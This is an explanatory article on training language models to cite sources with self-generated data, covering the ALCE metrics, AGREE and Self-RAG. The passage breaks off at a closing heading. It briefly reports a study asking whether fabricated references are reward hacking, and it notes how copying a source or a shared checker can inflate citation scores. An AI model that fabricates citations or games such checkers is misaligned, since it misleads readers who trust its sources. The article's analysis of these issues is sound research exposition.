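# Training language models to cite sources with self-generated and synthetic data

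## How models are taught to cite and how their citations are scored

To train language models to cite sources using self-generated or synthetic data, researchers have a language model write example answers, discard those whose citations fail an automatic check, and train a model on the rest. They began using these methods in 2023 because human-written answers with citations are expensive and few collections of them exist.

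A system that cites its sources takes a question and a few passages found by a search engine, then writes an answer with markers, usually numbers, linking each sentence to the passages meant to support it. If the question is when the United States broke away from Britain, a sentence on the declaration of July 1776 might cite two encyclopedia passages, and a sentence on the peace treaty of 1783 might cite a third. A reader who doubts either sentence can check the short passages it cites. Papers use different terms for this practice. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and found that 75% speak of citing, 62% of attributing and 13% of quoting, with many using more than one term.

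*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that many researchers use to measure progress. It contains 1,000 questions from each of three existing question sets. Some studies that use ALCE also use StrategyQA, a separate question set.

- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, each of which needs several short answers to cover its different readings.
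- ELI5 has how, why and what questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which call for an explanation of several sentences.
- QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list, 13 entries long on average, with the entries scattered over different Wikipedia passages.
- StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several reasoning steps, none of them spelled out in the question.

ALCE splits its text collections (Wikipedia for ASQA and QAMPARI, a filtered crawl of the web for ELI5) into 100-word passages. A person can check passages this short quickly, and several fit into a model's input at once.

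### Why models cite badly without training

Gao and colleagues first tried few-shot prompting, putting two worked examples in the model's input before the question and its passages. LLaMA-13B, a model trained only to continue text, fully supported 10.6% of its sentences on ASQA. Vicuna-13B, the same model after training to follow instructions, reached 51.1%, and ChatGPT reached 73.6%. On the harder ELI5 questions, ChatGPT fell to 51.1% and GPT-4 to 44.0%.

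The weakest models could copy facts out of the passages, but they cited the wrong passage or none at all. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, found much the same in LLaMA-2-7B, which cited sources for only a very small share of its sentences even with examples in the prompt. So using a passage and citing it seem to be separate skills. A model that has only learned to continue text has probably had little practice at citing, because ordinary text seldom contains a numbered set of passages followed by sentences that refer back to them.

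These models date from 2023, but newer ones have the same difficulty. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports from live web searches. The frontier models' links nearly always worked and mostly led to relevant pages, but those pages supported the specific claims only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark with higher citation accuracy, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The two evaluations covered different products and used different judges, so we can't tell from these ranges how good current systems are.

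Newer evidence also suggests that citing is a separate skill. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traces errors through research systems in which several models pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose in the model that assembles it. Only about 31% of those were fabrications, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as a supported sentence with no citation.

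Citing sources without being given any passages is a different task, and models do worse at it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of fabricated references in the assistants, with no comparable rise across the versions without that training. It remains unclear whether the rewards used in that training cause the fabrication. Naboulsi notes that simple obedience to the request would explain the results as well. Everything below concerns models that are given passages to cite.

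### The general recipe

Training is an obvious remedy, but Gao and colleagues left it for future work because none of their three question sets came with cited answers to train on. Writing such answers by hand is slow, since the writer has to read several passages, compose an answer and match each sentence to its evidence. Early systems such as OpenAI's WebGPT learned from human demonstrations, but the data was not made public. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 45% of the studies train a model in some way, and most of the field relies on prompting.

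Synthetic data gets around the shortage in four steps:

1. A model receives questions with retrieved passages and writes one or more cited answers to each.
2. An attribution checker, meaning any automatic judge of whether a passage supports a statement, compares the sentences with the passages they cite.
3. The researchers discard answers that score below some threshold, or rank the answers to each question and keep the best.
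4. A model trains on what remains, with the question and passages as input and the cited answer as the output to reproduce.

This training method depends on cited answers being easier to check than to write. A model that cites well only a quarter of the time is a poor assistant, but it can still supply good training examples if something can identify the well-cited answers.

Systems that train language models to cite differ mainly in which component writes the answer, which adds the citations and which scores them. The answers may come from the model being trained or from a stronger one. The scorer may be a small specialized classifier or a large language model prompted to grade. One component can fill two roles. In AGREE, described in *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the model writes the answers, and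 a separate classifier both adds the citations and scores the result.

A model can insert citations as it writes, or a second pass can add them to a finished draft. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme form of the second approach, in which ChatGPT answered ASQA questions from memory and a retriever then attached the closest passage to each sentence. Citation recall dropped from 73.6% to 26.7%. The answers were often correct, but no available passage resembled them closely enough for a match, which suggests that the quality of late citations is limited by how well the draft matches the available passages. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) reported better results for late citation. On ALCE, its best after-the-fact method covered 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for the best method that cites while writing. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify,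 citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but covered far fewer of the references (27% against 74%). The methods differ in more than when they add citations, so the comparison is weak evidence about timing alone.

### How an entailment model judges a citation

One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first has to accept the second. "The bridge opened in May 1937" entails "The bridge opened in the 1930s", but not the reverse. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how a premise, the evidence, relates to a hypothesis, the statement being tested. An NLI model usually chooses among entailment, contradiction and neither. In citation scoring, only entailment counts as support, so a passage that contradicts the sentence is scored the same as one on another subject.

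The entailment model most widely used here is called TRUE, after a study by Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022). *TRUE* compared 12 automatic measures of factual consistency on 11 datasets and found large entailment models among the best. The name now refers to two models, both 11-billion-parameter versions of the language model T5. Honovich and colleagues trained theirs on a single collection of deliberately difficult examples. The version that Gao and colleagues adopted was trained on six other collections, including FEVER and PAWS, which pairs sentences that share most of their words and often differ in meaning.

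The input to the entailment model is the word "premise", the title and text of each cited passage, the word "hypothesis", and then the sentence being checked. The passages count as supporting the sentence only if the model outputs "1". Systems that need a graded score can use the probability of entailment and set a threshold. The input leaves out the question and the rest of the answer, so when the sentence is "He was 25 at the time", the model isn't told who "he" is.

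### Citation recall and precision

ALCE computes both of its citation scores from the entailment model's yes-or-no output. φ(P, s) is 1 if the model classifies the text P as entailing the sentence s, and 0 otherwise. C is the set of passages that s cites.

The recall of a sentence s, written R(s), is 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise it is 0.

The citation recall of an answer is the average of R(s) over its sentences. Precision looks at one citation at a time. A citation c counts as irrelevant if two conditions hold together:

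φ(c, s) = 0, and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

In words, the passage cannot support the sentence alone, and the others manage without it. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and otherwise 0. Citation precision is the average over all citations in the answer. Citation F1 combines the two scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

To illustrate the rules, suppose someone asks about the history of the Panama Canal and the search returns four passages. Passage 1 gives the opening date, 15 August 1914. Passage 2 describes the failed French attempt of the 1880s. Passage 3 gives the date the United States handed the canal to Panama, 31 December 1999, and passage 4 names the canal's operator, the Panama Canal Authority. The model writes three sentences in response.

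| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panama Canal opened in August 1914. | 1 and 2 | 1 | passage 1: 1; passage 2: 0 |
| The United States handed the canal to Panama in 1999, and the Panama Canal Authority operates it. | 3 and 4 | 1 | passage 3: 1; passage 4: 1 |
| The Panama Canal joins the Atlantic to the Pacific. | 4 | 0 | passage 4: 0 |

Passage 2 is redundant because it doesn't give the opening date and passage 1 is sufficient on its own. Passages 3 and 4 each support half of their sentence, which needs both, so both citations count. The last sentence is unsupported because passage 4 doesn't mention an ocean. Two of the three sentences are supported, so recall is 67%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%, and F1 is about 63%.

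The definition of "irrelevant" is lenient toward redundant citations and harsh toward partial support. If passage 2 had also given the 1914 date, it would have been just as unnecessary, but it would have scored 1 because it would have supported the sentence by itself. Gao and colleagues intended this, since careful writers often cite more than one source for an important claim. But a passage that supports only part of a sentence scores 0 in ALCE when two others together support all of it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which used human judges, would give that passage credit as long as no single citation supports the whole sentence. This rule could not be used in ALCE because TRUE's output has no category for partial support. ALCE's recall judgments agreed with human judgments 85.1% of the time, and its precision judgments agreed 77.6%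 of the time.

It is also easy to get high citation scores by copying a source. Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top passage as the answer and cited that passage. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but the answers contained only 18.9% of the short answers that ASQA expects, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore reports correctness and fluency alongside citation scores. Similarly, filtering training data by citation scores alone will keep copied text whether or not it answers the question.

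ALCE's scoring scheme is still in use. *FineRef* (2026), a training method, reports citation F1 under ALCE's protocol with an 11-billion-parameter T5 scorer, and Hirsch and colleagues describe citation recall as the standard measure of factuality for research reports.

### Supported is not the same as true

The third sentence about the canal is true but scores zero. A false answer can just as easily get full marks, as it would if passage 1 had misprinted the date as 1941 and the answer had repeated it.

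The test behind most of these measures comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". Rashkin and colleagues decline to judge whether s is a fact and leave the quality of the source to separate measures. Honovich and colleagues also decline to judge whether a statement is true of the world, because that judgment depends on what the judge already knows and believes, whereas comparing two texts is a better-defined task.

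The filter in the training recipe therefore selects for fidelity to the passages. It can remove an invented statistic, but it keeps errors that come from the source and discards correct statements that have the wrong citation marker.

### Four ways to train on the results

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to use the remaining examples. It adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability the model assigns to each word of the example answers, including the citation markers.

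In distillation, a smaller model (the student) trains on examples generated by a stronger one (the teacher). Rejection sampling draws several answers to each question from one model and keeps only those that pass a test or score best, usually for supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question and shifts it toward the better answer, so the rejected answers are also useful for training.

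These methods work well together. Huang and colleagues first trained LLaMA-2-7B on cited answers from ChatGPT, because the small model cited too rarely to supply its own examples. They then applied rejection sampling, with rewards for correct content, citation recall and citation precision, and finished with reinforcement learning, which uses the same rewards to adjust the model directly. The resulting model beat ChatGPT on average on all three ALCE datasets. Scoring candidates sentence by sentence worked better than scoring whole answers. However, the citation rewards and the final citation scores came from the same entailment model, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

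A small experiment by Gao and colleagues helps to estimate the size of this problem. They drew four answers per question from ChatGPT and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall, which is rejection sampling without the training. People then judged a sample of the results. On ELI5, the automatic score rose by 10.2 points and the human score by 8.9, so nearly all of the improvement was real. On ASQA, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points but the human score by only 4.6, so roughly half of the gain came from answers that the checker scored higher even though they were no better supported. A model fine-tuned on the selected answers would have learned from those as well.

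## AGREE: a model's own answers with citations added by an entailment model

In AGREE, a model writes the answers it will be trained on, and the entailment model TRUE adds the citations. Ye, Sun and colleagues at Google Cloud introduced the method in *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding* (2023). The name stands for "Adaptation for Grounding Enhancement", and an answer is *grounded* to the extent that the retrieved passages support it. The method suits weaker models, which Gao and colleagues had found better at using passages than at citing them. Such a model's answers may be good enough to learn from once another model has matched each sentence to a source.

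### From a question to a training example

Ye and colleagues took questions from existing datasets and ignored the reference answers that came with them. Each question then went through five steps:

1. A search tool finds five Wikipedia passages, and the base model (the model before training) writes four different answers of three to five sentences. The prompt contains no worked examples and doesn't ask for citations.
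2. TRUE scores each sentence of each answer against each of the five passages, from 0 to 1. If the best score is above 0.7, the sentence gets a citation to that passage.
3. If no passage scores above 0.5, the sentence goes on a list of unsupported sentences.
4. The researchers average the support scores over each answer's sentences and keep the best of the four answers.
5. The model trains on that answer. The input is the question, the passages and an instruction to cite. The output is the cited answer, followed by the list of unsupported sentences.

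AGREE leaves worked examples out of the prompt because they would have biased the answers toward their style, and because the trained model would have to answer new questions without them. The threshold of 0.5 is where TRUE's output changes from "not entailed" to "entailed". AGREE uses a higher threshold of 0.7 for citations to make them more precise, so a sentence that scores between 0.5 and 0.7 gets no citation but isn't listed as unsupported either.

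Suppose the question is when the Sydney Opera House opened and who designed it. To keep the example small, the search returns three passages. Passage 1 reports that Queen Elizabeth II opened the building on 20 October 1973. Passage 2 reports that the Danish architect Jørn Utzon won the design competition in 1957, and passage 3 describes the Sydney Harbour Bridge. One of the four answers has these sentences, with invented scores:

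| Sentence | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sydney Opera House opened in October 1973. | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 | cites passage 1 |
| Jørn Utzon won the design competition. | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | cites passage 2 |
| The building follows Utzon's design. | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.01 | no citation, not listed |
| Construction cost 102 million Australian dollars. | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | listed as unsupported |

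The grounding score of an answer A with sentences s₁ to sₙ is

G(A, C) = (1/n) × [φ(E₁, s₁) + … + φ(Eₙ, sₙ)],

where C is the full set of citations, Eᵢ is the text that sentence i cites, and φ is TRUE's judgment of whether that text supports the sentence. This is essentially ALCE's citation recall. If an uncited sentence counts as zero, the answer above scores (0.97 + 0.95) ÷ 4 = 0.48. If the other three answers score 0.24, 0.31 and 0.40, this one becomes the training example. It keeps all four sentences, with markers on the first two, and ends with a line that lists the sentence about the cost. That sentence is true, but the passages don't contain the figure.

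AGREE uses TRUE to compare each sentence with one passage at a time, and gives each sentence at most one citation. It would probably list the earlier sentence about who received the Panama Canal and who operates it as unsupported, since neither passage covers all of it. The same sentence would get full marks under ALCE, which joins the cited passages before checking them. A model trained with AGREE would learn to treat sentences that need two sources as unsupported.

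### Why unsupported sentences stay in the answer

Deleting the unsupported sentences would make the training text cleaner but leave some answers incomplete. In one published training example, the question is whether Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, could have seen the bald spot of Frankenstein's monster from above. The answer gives Wadlow's height as 8 feet 11 inches, which the model must have memorized, because the passages don't mention it. It then cites a passage that gives the height of an actor who played the monster as 7 feet 4 inches. Without the unsupported sentence, the reader would have nothing to compare the actor's height with. Keeping the sentence with its label teaches the model to state the fact and to report that it has no source for it.

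A missing citation marker would not carry the same information because, as Ye and colleagues point out, some sentences only explain or connect and don't need a source.

The Wadlow example also shows how rough the labels can be. Its opening sentence, which answers "yes", has no citation and isn't on the list. Given the two thresholds, TRUE must have scored it between 0.5 and 0.7 against some passage, although none of the printed extracts mentions Wadlow. The citation for the actor's height is accurate, but one actor's height is weak evidence about a fictional monster, and AGREE has no step to detect this. *FineRef* objects more broadly that training only on answers with accurate citations assumes the retrieved passages are relevant to the question, so the model isn't trained to reject a passage that supports a sentence but is irrelevant to the question. *FineRef* adds a second classifier to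 look for such citations.

### Searching again with the unsupported sentences

The labels have a practical use after training. Ye and Sun (2024), in *Effective large language model adaptation for improved grounding*, explain that the list lets the model refine its answer by looking for the evidence it lacks. Ye and colleagues call this "test-time adaptation", although the model's parameters don't change. It works as a loop:

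1. The search tool retrieves passages for the question, and the trained model writes a cited answer and its list of unsupported sentences.
2. The program saves every passage that the answer cites.
3. If the list has entries, the program uses those sentences as new search queries. If the list is empty, it looks for more passages with the original question.
4. The saved passages go to the front of the model's next input, new results fill the remaining places, and the model answers again.

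The experiments allowed the model four answers per question and scored the last. Passages that the model never cites are removed as it answers, to make room for new ones.

In one example of the loop, the model was asked about the largest wave ever recorded. It first answered that the wave occurred in Lituya Bay, Alaska, but the only passage it cited didn't say that the wave was the largest. The system then searched with the unsupported sentence and found an encyclopedia article on tsunamis that gives the wave's height as 524 metres and calls it the highest on record. The model cited that article in its next answer. Searching again can also help when every sentence has support. Asked who played the Weasley brothers in the Harry Potter films, the model first named the actors who played the twins, with a correct citation. Given more passages on the same question, it added the actor who played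 Percy.

### Why the training text stays close to the model's own answers

AGREE's stated aim is to improve citations without moving the model far from what it would have written anyway. As a formula, the researchers want a trained model M_A that maximizes

E[ M_B(A | Q, D) × 1{G(A, D) ≥ τ} ], with the answer A drawn from M_A(· | Q, D).

M_B(A | Q, D) is the base model's probability of producing answer A given question Q and the collection of passages D. The second factor is 1 if the grounding score reaches a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore zero for answers below the threshold, and among the rest it is higher for answers the base model was more likely to produce.

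Ye and colleagues kept the best of four samples for each question as a practical substitute for optimizing this formula directly. Every question therefore contributes an example written by the base model. Direct optimization would favor a model that always gave the single most likely answer above the threshold. A fixed threshold would also have excluded most open-ended questions, whose answers tend to score lower than answers to factual ones.

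Selection of this sort can only shift the text so far. An answer can't win unless it is among the four samples, so selection can make any given answer at most four times as likely as before. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved a tighter limit on the average shift. They measured it by KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much likelier the selected answers have become. For the best of n samples, it is at most

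ln(n) − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 4 this comes to 0.64, so a selected answer is typically at most about 1.9 times as likely as before selection. Beirami and colleagues showed that the real shift can be much smaller than the formula's value, though earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. Answers from a person or another model have no such limit, since the base model might almost never have produced them.

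The limit applies to the text before TRUE adds its markers, and it doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays close to the base model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agarwal, 2025) found that models lost more of their older abilities the further training moved their answers on the new task from their original ones, measured by KL divergence. Fine-tuning on outside answers could move them arbitrarily far. This supports AGREE's choice to train on the model's own answers, but *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that the relation between KL divergence and lost abilities did not always hold in its experiments.

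Chen and colleagues also tested a procedure close to AGREE's. They sampled answers once from models of up to 8 billion parameters, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the same models on them for two passes. The models still got noticeably worse at other tasks. Sampling new answers from the current model before each pass largely prevented this. AGREE also samples answers only once, from the base model, and its Llama version was trained on them for four passes, so it may have lost some skills too. Ye and colleagues tested only question answering, which would not reveal a decline in other skills such as arithmetic or following instructions.

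On those tests, the answers stayed about as correct as before. Without further searching, text-bison's answers included 39.5% of the expected short answers on ASQA with both few-shot prompting and AGREE, while Llama's included 35.2% with few-shot prompting and 35.7% with AGREE. The clearest loss was on QAMPARI, where Llama's score fell from 21.0% to 17.1%.

### What training achieved

The several thousand training queries came from StrategyQA, FEVER and Natural Questions (NQ), which contains factual questions that real users asked. Ye and colleagues trained text-bison, which Google offered through an online interface, and the chat version of Meta's openly available Llama-2-13B. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

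They compared the results with few-shot prompting of the same models on five test sets. Only two of them, NQ and StrategyQA, had supplied training questions. The other three were ASQA, QAMPARI and a private Google collection of customer-support questions, whose answers have to come from support documents instead of Wikipedia. The table gives citation recall in percent, with one answer per question and no further searching.

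| Model and training | NQ | StrategyQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-bison, few-shot prompting | 52.1 | 13.6 | 47.3 | 22.7 | 30.2 |
| text-bison, AGREE | 67.9 | 33.4 | 65.9 | 60.1 | 55.8 |
| text-bison, AGREE with NQ only | 62.3 | 33.0 | 56.0 | 43.7 | 40.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, few-shot prompting | 42.8 | 20.6 | 38.2 | 10.2 | 30.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, AGREE | 50.5 | 25.5 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 50.6 |
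| Llama-2-13B, AGREE with NQ only | 47.4 | 25.0 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 44.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on text-bison's answers | 59.1 | 30.5 | 58.5 | 52.5 | 48.1 |

AGREE raised citation recall on every test set for both models. Precision also rose, from 49.8% to 70.5% on ASQA for text-bison. According to Ye and colleagues, the prompted models scored low because they put citations after the full stop, against instructions, or cited passages that were on topic but didn't support the sentence. They also added facts that the passages didn't contain. Some of the gain from training therefore comes from learning the citation format, which is useful but easier than learning to judge evidence.

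The customer-support results are the best evidence that the skill transfers. Neither model had trained on that kind of document, yet recall rose by 25.6 points for text-bison and 20.0 for Llama. The trained models also had no worked examples from the new subject, which few-shot prompting needs. Answering from memory and then attaching citations with an entailment model reached only 7.9% with text-bison, presumably because the model knew little about the company's products. AGREE also adds citations after the answers are written when it builds its training data, but the model is given the passages before it writes.

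Even after training, text-bison supported only a third of its sentences on StrategyQA. Answers like the one about Wadlow mix retrieved facts, remembered facts, and conclusions that no single passage states, so the low score is partly due to the task itself.

Training on NQ alone still beat prompting on every test set, but on unfamiliar material the improvement was much smaller than with all three sources. On customer support, text-bison's recall was 40.5%, against 55.8% with all three. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of questions. Leaving out two sources may also have made the training set smaller, which could explain part of the difference.

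### The price of an answer

A trained model doesn't need worked examples in its input, so it takes less computation to run than a prompted one. The language model processed an average of 1,210 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question with AGREE and 2,800 with few-shot prompting. When citations were attached to answers written from memory, the language model processed 360 tokens, but the entailment model processed another 3,520. AGREE needs the entailment model only to prepare the training data.

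Repeated searching cancels the saving, since four answers take 4,840 tokens, well above what few-shot prompting uses. But it raised text-bison's citation recall from 33.4% to 39.2% on StrategyQA and from 55.8% to 60.2% on customer support. The answers also became more complete. Text-bison gave 53.1% of the expected short answers on NQ, up from 50.0%, and Llama gained 3.1 points on NQ and 3.7 on ASQA. *FineRef* reports a citation F1 of 75.1% for AGREE on ASQA. That figure probably includes the extra searching, since text-bison's recall and precision without it give an F1 of about 68%.

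So most of the improvement in citations comes from the training. The extra searches do more for correctness, which training alone hardly changed, because a model can report only facts that are in its passages or that it remembers.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In the last row of the table, Llama is trained on text-bison's answers instead of its own, which makes AGREE a form of distillation. TRUE still supplies the citations. Llama's recall on ASQA was 58.5%, up from 50.2% when it trained on its own answers but below text-bison's 65.9%. Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to better-grounded examples and the remaining gap to Llama's weaker abilities.

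The base model's own answers are therefore not always the best training data, even though they are closest to what it would naturally write. Using text-bison's answers did little harm to correctness on these tests (35.2% on ASQA, against 35.7% with Llama's own answers). But their advantage did not extend fully to customer support, where recall was slightly lower than with Llama's own answers (48.1% against 50.6%), though precision was slightly higher. A company may also prefer its model's own answers for legal reasons, because the owners of a proprietary model can restrict how others use models trained on its output.

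### One checker in every role

Ye and colleagues used TRUE to add the citations, identify unsupported sentences, select the training answers and evaluate the trained models. They acknowledge that TRUE's limitations affect both the data and the scores.

Gao and colleagues' earlier experiment, which picked the best of four ChatGPT answers, gives a rough idea of how much this could inflate the results. On ASQA, the automatic score rose 4 points more than the human one. An error of that size would leave most of text-bison's 18.6-point gain. But in AGREE, TRUE attaches every citation as well as choosing among answers, and the model then trains on the result, so the inflation could be larger. Only human ratings of the trained models' answers could show how much larger.

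Ye and colleagues point out that TRUE handles partial support poorly. Models trained on citations selected with TRUE may therefore avoid partial citations that a careful writer would include. The test scores don't capture this loss because they are also computed with TRUE. Ye and colleagues suggest adding examples in which people have marked partial support, but this would require some of the human labor that AGREE was meant to avoid. They also warn that a plausible but wrong citation can make an unsupported statement more convincing to readers.

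## Self-RAG: training a model to write judgments of its own support

A model trained with AGREE ends its answer with a list of the sentences it has no source for. *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which the model writes such judgments throughout the answer, and a program uses them to choose among several possible next sentences. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for passages and gives them to a model to answer from.

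### Four kinds of judgment

The model expresses its judgments in *reflection tokens*. These are extra entries in its vocabulary, and it predicts them in the same way as words. There are four types:

| Type | Question it answers | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Does the next sentence need a search? | yes, no, or continue with the passage already found |
| IsRel | Does the passage help to answer the question? | relevant or irrelevant |
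| IsSup | Does the passage support the sentence? | fully, partially, or not at all (which includes contradiction) |
| IsUse | Is the whole answer helpful? | 5 (best) to 1 |

The first three apply to one segment of the answer at a time, which is one sentence in the experiments. IsUse appears once, at the end, and does not depend on whether the answer is true. Retrieve lets the model write some things, such as a poem, without searching first.

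IsSup is the system's attribution checker. Unlike TRUE's output, it has a middle category, so a passage that supports half of a sentence gets partial credit.

### From GPT-4's labels to a trained model

Asai and colleagues built the training data in stages, using three different models:

1. GPT-4 labels a sample of existing questions and answers, with a separate prompt for each type of token. This produced between 3,831 labels (for usefulness) and 19,317 (for relevance).
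2. A *critic*, which starts out as Llama-2-7B, trains on these labels until it can imitate GPT-4's judgments. This is distillation, but of a judge instead of a writer.
3. The critic goes through about 150,000 existing pairs of instructions and answers, and a program inserts its tokens and the retrieved passages into the answers.
4. The *generator*, Llama-2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trains on the result. It learns to produce the text and the tokens together, but not the passages, which the training objective skips.

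The critic is not used after the third stage. Reinforcement learning takes much more compute because a separate reward model usually has to keep scoring new answers throughout training.

In the third stage, the critic first judges whether an instruction needs evidence. If it does, the retriever searches with both the question and the finished answer. For each sentence of the answer, the critic then judges whether it needs a passage and, if so, rates the retrieved passages. The program inserts a passage that the critic rates as relevant and at least partially supportive. If several qualify, it uses the one the retriever ranked highest. If none qualifies, it inserts one at random, along with its unfavorable label.

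Self-RAG keeps poorly supported sentences in its training data, whereas most systems of this kind would discard the answer. One training example asks for a situation in which a person has to delegate tasks. The retriever found only a passage about business workshops for a sentence about a graphic designer who makes the invitations to an event. The critic marked the passage irrelevant, but the sentence stayed. The generator can learn from such cases what weak evidence looks like. Selection happens later, when the model answers new questions.

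The judgments and the matching of sentences to passages are synthetic, but all the answers come from existing datasets. People wrote many of them, including those in Natural Questions and ASQA, but OpenAI's models wrote the answers in two Alpaca collections and ShareGPT, which together supply 44% of the examples. Self-RAG therefore gives up AGREE's aim of keeping the training text close to what the model would have written itself.

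The training passages are also unusually good matches because the retriever searched with the finished answer. When the trained model answers a new question, the retriever can search with only the question and the previous sentence.

### How the program chooses a sentence

Before each sentence, the program compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the Retrieve token. It searches if "yes" makes up more than a threshold share of their total, normally 0.2. Asai and colleagues set the threshold to 0 for ASQA because every answer there needs citations.

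The model then processes the retrieved passages in parallel and writes one candidate sentence from each. Each candidate's citation is the passage it came from, so each sentence has only one source, as in AGREE.

Each candidate y, written from passage d in reply to question x, gets the score

f(y, d) = p(y | x, d, earlier text) + w₁ × s(IsRel) + w₂ × s(IsSup) + w₃ × s(IsUse).

The first term is the probability of the text. The other terms come from the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible values of each token:

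- s(IsRel) is the probability of "relevant".
- s(IsSup) is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported".
- s(IsUse) is an average in which the ratings from 1 to 5 count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Self-RAG first rescales the probabilities for each type so that they add up to 1. The default weights are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness.

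Suppose the question is when the Channel Tunnel opened, and the search returns two passages. Passage 1 reports that Queen Elizabeth II and President Mitterrand opened the tunnel on 6 May 1994. Passage 2 describes the construction work, which began in 1988, but doesn't give the opening date. From passage 1 the model writes "The Channel Tunnel opened in May 1994." From passage 2 it writes "The Channel Tunnel opened in 1994 after six years of work." With invented probabilities, and treating each sentence as a complete answer so that it also gets a usefulness token, the scores might be:

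| | Sentence from passage 1 | Sentence from passage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Relevance score | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Probability of full, partial and no support | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |
| Support score | 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94 | 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 |
| Usefulness score | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.05 + 0.95 + 0.94 + 0.40 = 2.34 | 0.08 + 0.85 + 0.45 + 0.35 = 1.73 |

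The second sentence is more probable, but the first scores 0.61 higher overall, and 0.49 of that difference comes from the support score. A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so it is usually small, and the reflection tokens largely determine which sentence is chosen.

In longer answers, the best first sentence doesn't always lead to the best answer. The program therefore uses beam search, which keeps the two highest-scoring partial answers after each sentence. With five passages, each of the two can continue in five ways, so the program chooses the next two from ten candidates. It can also apply a strict rule, such as dropping every candidate that the model marks as having no support.

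### Results on ASQA

Asai and colleagues tested citations on ALCE's version of ASQA. All the models in the table received retrieved passages, and the figures are percentages.

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall | Expected short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.9 | 4.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on the same answers without tokens or passages | 5.0 | 7.5 | 31.0 |
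| Llama-2-13B, chat version | 19.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| ChatGPT | 65.1 | 76.6 | 40.7 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 66.9 | 67.8 | 30.0 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 70.3 | 71.3 | 31.7 |

The larger Self-RAG model has a citation F1 of about 71%, roughly the same as ChatGPT's 70%, but its answers are less complete. The 7B model includes slightly fewer of the expected short answers than the same base model trained without tokens, so here too the training improved citations without improving correctness.

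The jump from 5.0% to 66.9% precision overstates what the tokens contribute. The model in the second row was trained without passages or citations, and at test time it had to follow a written instruction to add numbered markers. Self-RAG doesn't have to learn to place markers, because its generation procedure determines its citations. Its training data also included 3,897 examples from ASQA, which the ordinary chat models may not have been trained on.

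These scores avoid one weakness of AGREE's. ALCE computes them with TRUE, which wasn't used in Self-RAG's training, so the model can't have learned TRUE's particular errors from its data. GPT-4 and TRUE may still make some of the same mistakes.

The ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, provide a better control. Asai and colleagues trained these versions on 50,000 examples and tested them on 150 ASQA questions, on PopQA (questions about little-known subjects) and on PubHealth (health claims to verify). A version whose training examples always included the top passage, but no tokens, did much worse than the full system. Using only the top-ranked passage at test time lowered results sharply on PopQA and ASQA, and leaving the support score out of the formula lowered the ASQA results.

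*OneGen* (2024) also found, in an independent test, that choosing among passages helps. Self-RAG's results on PopQA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, improved as the number of candidate passages rose from one to five.

Self-RAG also relies less on memory than ordinary models do. Asai and colleagues checked whether the retrieved passages contained the models' correct answers on PopQA and TriviaQA. For Self-RAG, 2% of the correct answers were missing from the passages, compared with 15% to 20% for the Alpaca and Llama-2 chat models.

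### Trading fluency for support

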